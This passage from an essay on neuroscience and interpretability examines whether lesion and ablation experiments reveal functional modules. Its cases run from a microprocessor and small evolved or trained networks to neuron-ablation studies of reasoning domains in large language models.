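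The chip's lack of redundancy helps explain why disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, whereas an animal can usually lose a neuron without any visible effect. Redundancy makes single lesions harder to interpret, as it did with the backup heads in GPT-2, and random variation and learning add to the difficulty. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that if a method fails on the chip, there is little reason to trust it on a brain, because the chip behaves the same way every time, has one kind of transistor and lets the experimenter reach every part.

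Sejnowski's objection about software seems stronger. The same processor can run any program, but in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Engineers designed the 6502 so that no part would belong to a particular game, so any transistor that appeared specific to Donkey Kong could not really be so. Evolution and practice, however, could make a patch of cortex specialise in faces. The chip therefore proves that a selective deficit can occur without a specialised part, but it can't show how often neuroscientists mistakenly infer such a part from a deficit. Jonas and Kording accept that large mammalian brains are far more specialised than the processor.

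The size of the lesions matters too. A single transistor is a very small part of a working unit. Jonas and Kording concede that removing something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the console's functions, but they don't think this would amount to understanding. Such a result could still support a claim about modules, since researchers can learn that a part does a distinct job without learning how.

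Benster adds that their test recorded only whether a game started, while brain lesions tend to alter behaviour by degrees. In an experiment by Vladimirov and colleagues, for example, zebrafish larvae began to swim more often after a laser destroyed cells in an area thought to be important for swimming, a change that a test with two outcomes would have missed. A player's score is a finer measure, and one group of researchers used it to test lesions in a much smaller system.

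### A network with 51 connections

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm had selected its connections and their strengths. A separate network compressed each frame into six numbers. The 19-neuron network received the numbers from two frames, so that it could detect which way the laser shots were moving, and selected one of six actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for people.

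The researchers removed each neuron and each connection in turn and played thousands of games after each removal. The most important neurons were two of the inputs, and the most important connection was a loop from neuron 0 to itself. But removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost no harm.

To resolve the contradiction, they removed the parts in 1,000 random orders and calculated Shapley values. This took about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, including lesions to neurons. The connections alone have more than 2,000 trillion possible combinations. The loop again came out as highly important, and one input to neuron 0 as harmful. Testing pairs of connections showed that these two interacted strongly.

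| Removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Loop on neuron 0 | much worse |
| Harmful input to neuron 0 | little change |
| Both of these connections | restored |
| Neuron 0 with all its connections | little change |

Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. The input excites it and the loop inhibits it, so in the intact network the two roughly cancel and the player keeps moving and shooting. Without the loop, the network selects doing nothing too often and the player stands still. Removing the input as well lets the player move again. Sprague saw the same kind of recovery in his half-blind cats, but this network is too simple to heal or reorganise. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have deleted the input, but instead it added a second connection to cancel it.

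A two-part version shows why the input got a negative Shapley value even though removing it changed so little. Suppose the player scores 20 when it has the input but not the loop, and 100 otherwise. Removing the input first leaves the score at 100, but removing it after the loop raises the score from 20 to 100. Averaging over the two orders gives the input a value of −40 and the loop a value of +40.

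Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that lesioning one element at a time gives biased results, and they recommend using single lesions to test a definite hypothesis rather than to map functions. They are right about the bias if the aim is to learn how the parts work together, since no single lesion showed what the loop was for. Yet single lesions did reveal the loop, and their results correctly indicated that the intact network could do without neuron 0, which the Shapley values ranked as the most important neuron. The best evidence for the mechanism came afterwards, when the researchers looked at the activity of four neurons and saw them competing.

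Lesions that lowered the score more also disturbed the correlations among the neurons more. Anyone comparing the two results would have gained false confidence in the ranking from single lesions, because both measures came from the same lesions and neither could capture effects that appear only when two parts are missing. The Shapley values showed no such relationship with the disturbance in correlations.

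The researchers had complete access to this network, but because it had evolved, they had no description of how it worked to check their findings against. A stricter test needs a network whose algorithm was specified in advance, like the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. Even in that transformer, the correct circuit depended on what replaced the removed connections.

### Modules in the wiring and modules at work

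Another approach is to build modules into a network's wiring and test whether they develop separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained networks with two groups of neurons, each of which saw a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could recognise its own digit and send the other group only one bit of information, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

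The neurons within each group were densely connected, and the researchers varied p, the proportion of possible connections between the groups that existed. They measured how modular the wiring was with a standard index, Q, which compares the connections inside groups with the number expected if the wiring were random. For two equal groups like these,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when everything is connected and approaches 0.5 as the groups separate. To measure specialisation, they compared how well a group served for its own digit, a, with how well it served for the other digit, b:

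specialisation = (a − b) / (a + b).

The result is 0.5 if a group's neurons support 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on the other, and 0 if they support 90% on both.

An earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used groups of 100 neurons, with up to 10,000 connections between them in each direction. It measured a and b in three ways: by retraining the output connections, by searching for the 5% of connections most useful for one digit, and by checking how similar a group's activity stayed when only one digit changed.

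| Connections each way | p | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.35 | little or none |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 | clear on one measure |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | starting to rise on the other two |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | highest |

The groups took on separate jobs only when they were almost disconnected from each other. The later study used groups of 25 neurons and replaced the search for useful connections with ablation, and again found only weak specialisation when Q was above 0.4. This makes sense because the training rewarded only right answers. A hundred connections can carry much more than one bit, and the training did not penalise the groups for sharing the rest of their information.

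Many of these networks were nearly decomposable by Simon's standard of weak links between subsystems, yet their parts didn't do distinct jobs. A brain wiring map that shows dense clusters with few connections between them is therefore weak evidence that each cluster has its own function. The networks are very small and the task is artificial, so the values of Q shouldn't be applied to a brain.

Specialisation depended on more than wiring. It fell when the two digits tended to be the same, since recognising one then indicated the other, and rose when neurons or connections were scarce. When both groups received both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation also changed as information passed between the groups, so measurements taken at slightly different times could give different results.

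### Structure in random networks

Béna and Goodman found a problem with their own methods. They had planned to freeze a trained group, retrain its output connections to name a digit, and treat success as a sign that the group had learned to recognise that digit. But the retrained outputs performed excellently even when the connections inside the group were random and untrained. The group's activity still carried plenty of information about the picture, and the output connections alone learned to recognise the digit from it.

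They solved this by forcing the signal through a layer of only five neurons, which could convey which digit it was but not much of the picture. The search for useful connections had a similar weakness. Other researchers had shown that just choosing which connections to keep in a random network can yield a subset that performs a task well. Béna and Goodman checked that the subsets they found worked substantially better in trained networks than in random ones.

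Random systems are useful tests because they take almost no effort to make and are known to have no learned division of labour. Van den Heuvel and colleagues used random lesions in this way against lesion network mapping, and an untrained copy can do the same for an artificial network. If retrained outputs identify the digit 95% of the time in the trained network and 94% of the time in the untrained copy, at most one percentage point of that accuracy is evidence of anything the network learned.

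## Whether ablation shows modules in large language models

Researchers can use an untrained copy of a language model as a baseline, but nobody has an engineer's diagram of the model, so claims about its modules depend on the kinds of experiment that neuroscientists use on brains. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Pengrui Han and colleagues use controlled stimuli, ablation and crossed dissociations to argue that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain.

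Brain imaging has linked different kinds of thinking to different networks of brain areas. Han and colleagues consider four of these networks. One serves language, and the "multiple demand" network is active during maths, logic and reading computer code. The theory-of-mind network helps people work out what others think and feel, and a fourth network helps them predict how objects behave. The researchers asked whether tasks that rely on the same network in people also rely on the same neurons in a language model.

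### Forty-six tasks made of matched pairs

Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, which are two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different right answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt and answer | Alternative prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses: stand | The actress: stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129: 3 | 130 − 129: 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Torch on rough charcoal: absorbs | Torch on a shiny knife: reflects |
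| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition: joyful | Ali lost the competition: sad |

The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters, which are mostly connection weights. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it answered correctly both times. They also dropped any task for that model if it answered fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly both times, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

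They used attribution patching to find the neurons behind each task. A neuron's score was the difference between its activity on the two prompts in a pair, multiplied by the slope of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activity. They summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons in the MLP blocks, which was 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

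On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of all the neurons selected for either, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Each set had 1,311 neurons, so tasks in the same domain shared about 300 neurons and tasks in different domains about 76. Two random sets of that size would share about one, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than chance predicts.

The researchers then ablated the neurons selected for one task while a model worked on the original prompt of another, by giving those neurons the values they have on the alternative prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

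| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

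The last three columns show a double dissociation, on average, for every pair of domains, and losses were larger within domains than across them in all six models. But formal reasoning has so many tasks that it accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between losses within and across domains was not statistically significant in either direction.

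### Vocabulary, a weak model and three replacements

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. Han and colleagues therefore measured prompt similarity in four ways. A program that sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap scored 0.78 for agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity predicted. The excess was 0.14 standard deviations when similarity was based on a model of sentence meaning, and at least 0.38 with the three cruder measures.

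They also ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2. The model answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but only 3 to 9% of pairs in the other domains, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. The grouping by domain was much weaker than in the large models and came mostly from the language tasks. The researchers conclude that the modular pattern appears only in a model that can do the tasks.

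This is good evidence that the prompts alone don't create the pattern. But if the difference between two prompts barely affects GPT-2, attribution patching will find little, however the model is organised. Tasks could also share neurons in a capable model without sharing a kind of reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Format can't explain all the sharing, since maths tasks share neurons with code tasks whose answers are often words such as "open" or "win". Comparing tasks with the same template but different subjects would help show how much it explains.

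The researchers repeated the ablations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using averages and zeros as replacement values. The table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks in other domains in brackets.

| Neurons selected for | Value from the alternative prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
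| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The same-domain loss is larger in every cell, but its size depends heavily on the replacement. Replacing the physical-reasoning neurons' values with averages lowers the score by 1.8 points, so the model can answer nearly all the questions without the information these neurons carry. It makes many more mistakes when they carry the wrong information, so they can still affect its answers. Other neurons may make them largely unnecessary by carrying the same information or acting as backups, in which case constancy fails.

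Han and colleagues prefer values from the alternative prompt because they keep each neuron within its normal range, which helps with isolation. But these values can also understate the losses across domains. Changing 132 to 130 in a sum leaves the grammar alone, so a neuron that tracks grammar will have nearly the same value on both prompts. Swapping the values then does almost nothing, whether or not arithmetic depends on that neuron. Zeroing avoids this problem, and zeroing the language neurons still lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points. This is the study's clearest evidence that changing one set of selected neurons can leave the other sets' tasks largely unaffected.

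### Shared machinery that the pairs cancel

The subtraction also affects which neurons the researchers select. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if the model's performance depends on it. The method could therefore miss neurons that the model uses in every domain, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

Suppose a model has three parts. Part G has the value 5 on every prompt. Part A is 1 or −1 depending on the answer to a sum, and part B is 1 or −1 depending on the answer to a social question. The margin in favour of the right answer is G × A for sums and G × B for social questions, so it is 5 for both on the original prompts.

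| | Part G | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on sums | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Score on social questions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Margin on sums after swapping in the alternative value | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Margin on social questions after the same swap | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Margin on sums after zeroing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Margin on social questions after zeroing | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An experimenter would select A for sums and B for social questions, find no overlap, and get a perfect double dissociation by swapping or zeroing them. A and B are separate, but both tasks also depend on G, which the experimenter would never think to remove because it scored zero.

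The large models probably do contain something like G. Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were common in the early layers, and suggest that the model first processes the sentence and then reasons about it. In one social task, the model must decide whether Ali is Wei's boss after reading that Ali "gives orders to" or "gets orders from" Wei. To do this, it must work out who did what to whom, yet replacing the language neurons hardly affected the social tasks. Most likely, pairs such as "stand" and "stands" select neurons for particular points of grammar and miss the neurons that do most of the sentence processing, because those respond alike to both prompts.

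Since all these neurons add to the same running sum, the physical-reasoning neurons could be using what the social ones contribute, and the experiments don't rule that out. The neurons are selective, but they haven't been shown to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Han and colleagues don't claim encapsulation, and they stress that different kinds of reasoning have to interact. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may take deduction, a grasp of people's motives and some physics. It is not yet known whether results from short, uniform prompts transfer to text like that.

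### Below the top 0.1%

The cutoff leaves out 99.9% of the neurons, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other cutoffs. The overlaps below are averages for the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B. The column for random sets gives the overlap expected by chance.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
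|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains remained significant at every cutoff, but the ratio of the two overlaps fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues explain that larger sets include weaker neurons that many tasks share, and also overlap more by chance. But chance accounts for little of the change, since subtracting the 2.6 expected by chance from both overlaps in the last row raises the ratio only to about 1.5.

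The less selective neurons also matter a great deal to the tasks. Raising the share of neurons ablated from 0.1% to 5% added about 25 points to the loss within domains and 15 to the loss across them. Such losses aren't simply additive, but they suggest that much of the computation happens outside the most selective neurons, in parts of the network that the domains share more evenly.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a stricter definition of what a task needs. They looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of a model's performance when everything outside the circuit was replaced with matched values. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five language tasks, covering grammar and word meaning, and five tasks covering reasoning and knowledge. The typical overlap was 0.15 between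 two language circuits and 0.11 between a language circuit and a reasoning circuit. They found no single language network that was separate from the rest.

That ratio, about 1.4, is close to the one Han and colleagues obtained with their widest sets. The match means little by itself because the two studies differ in many ways. For example, Hanna and colleagues compared connections rather than neurons. But both results are consistent with the most influential neurons dividing by domain and the larger set that can perform a task dividing much less. The circuits' abilities were still somewhat separate, with language circuits performing other language tasks better than reasoning tasks and reasoning circuits doing the reverse.

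### Earlier attempts with brain-imaging contrasts

Neuroscientists usually find the language network with a *localizer*, a pair of conditions designed to differ in one mental process. People read sentences and lists of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as the network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same contrast on language models. In each of ten models, they set to zero the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. All ten then did much worse on language tests. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one of them repeated "fool". Removing random units did little harm.

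Hanna and colleagues object that some units in these models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to find these extreme units, and disturbing them can ruin a model regardless of their function. The damage could therefore come from removing a few extreme units rather than a language network.

Localizers for reasoning worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social reasoning in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Its social localizer compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and its maths localizer compared hard sums with easy ones.

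Zeroing the units that responded most reduced performance no more than zeroing random ones. On one maths test, zeroing the *least* active units reduced performance the most. On all three social tests, zeroing the units from the maths localizer reduced performance more than zeroing those from the social localizer. Jamaa and colleagues say these findings call into question whether the contrasts used in localizers find the units that cause the behaviour.

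The selectivity can be weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studied a model with units arranged on a surface, as in cortex, and reported a difference between conditions of 0.54 standard deviations for maths units and 0.15 for social units. If the responses follow a bell curve, a social unit with that selectivity would respond more to a social item than to a control item only about 54% of the time. Han and colleagues point out that this work did not test whether the sets of units overlapped or whether they affected behaviour.

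Han and colleagues' method should do better than a localizer because multiplying by the slope discards neurons that respond without affecting the answer. The contrast with Jamaa and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Most of the large losses Han and colleagues found came from giving neurons misleading values, whereas the earlier study set neurons to zero. When Han and colleagues zeroed social neurons, other social tasks lost 1.5 points and tasks in other domains lost 0.6. That difference was statistically reliable but small enough to be easy to miss.

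### Comparing damaged models with patients

Another way to test the claim that models are organised like brains is to see if damage impairs both in similar ways. Roll and colleagues compared their lesioned models with 6,000 samples from a bank of recorded speech, scored for the same symptoms. The speakers included people with five types of aphasia and a comparison group without it.

| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
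|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In 561 texts that speech specialists had checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 matched a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did. Two earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found partial resemblances when they looked for them, but they conclude that the differences are much greater, and that human symptoms probably depend on how the brain happens to be organised rather than on language itself.

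Some of the differences come from the procedure. The models always output the most likely next token, which encourages loops. They also had only about a billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

These results don't refute Han and colleagues, because they found the four domains mixed together in the same layers, so zeroing a random share of one layer's weights would affect all four. Random damage rarely separates modules that are in the same place. But the results do limit the comparison with the brain to a broad grouping of tasks. Even that grouping is partly an assumption, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, as the researchers acknowledge.

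Han and colleagues compare the resemblance between models and brains to bats and birds evolving wings separately. Training doesn't penalise a model for using many neurons, so they argue that modularity can arise without the brain's need to save energy. If the models are modular, this argument seems right. However, the models learned from text that people wrote, so they are less independent of human minds than bats' wings are of birds' wings.

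A more ambitious proposal uses stroke patients as an outside standard for judging what a language model's parts do. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) first trained a statistical model to predict which of 24 brain regions were damaged in a patient from the kinds of mistake the patient made. They used data from 214 patients who named pictures and 184 who completed sentences. They then added noise to a 13-billion-parameter language model, one layer at a time, and gave it the same tests. From its mistakes, they used the statistical model to predict which brain regions would be damaged in a patient who made the same kinds of mistake.

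The researchers compared each imaginary lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose mistakes were most similar. The imaginary lesion matched those patients better than it matched random patients in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions, but the average correlation was only 0.013 and 0.071 higher, respectively.

Even a larger improvement would be weak evidence about the language model. The statistical model has learned where people who make certain mistakes tend to have damage, so given any list of mistakes, it should predict lesions like those of people who make them. A randomly generated list could pass the same test if it roughly resembled a person's mistakes, so such lists would be a useful control. Fridriksson and colleagues caution that a match doesn't mean that the two systems use the same mechanism. For instance, damaged models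 rarely confused speech sounds, and their failures to respond seemed to have different causes from patients' failures.

Patients could still provide a real check if researchers used results on one test to predict results on another. Suppose a damaged model makes the same naming mistakes as a certain group of patients. Researchers could then use those patients' records to predict which mistakes the model should make when completing sentences, and the prediction could easily turn out wrong.

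### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Two explanations fit most of these results, but they make different predictions. Either a large language model has a fairly separate module for each kind of reasoning, or the different kinds share most of their mechanisms and differ mainly in a small number of neurons that make a particular answer more likely.

| Experiment | If each domain has its own module | If most machinery is shared |
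|---|---|---|
| Select neurons by the harm that removing them does, without comparing pairs | Domains still have mostly separate neurons | Domains have many neurons in common |
| Ask social and maths questions that both need a number as the answer | Little overlap | More overlap than with ordinary answers |
| Keep one domain's neurons and a common part for reading, and replace the rest | The model can do that domain's tasks | The model fails |

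The first experiment would need several replacements, lesions matched for the harm they do to ordinary text, and removals in groups to expose backups.

The third experiment tests whether the selected neurons are enough, which Han and colleagues didn't examine. Success would depend on what counts as the common part. If that part had to include most of the network, the remainder would be a module for physics only in a narrow sense. It might be more accurate to call it the place where a mostly shared computation selects "floats" or "sinks".
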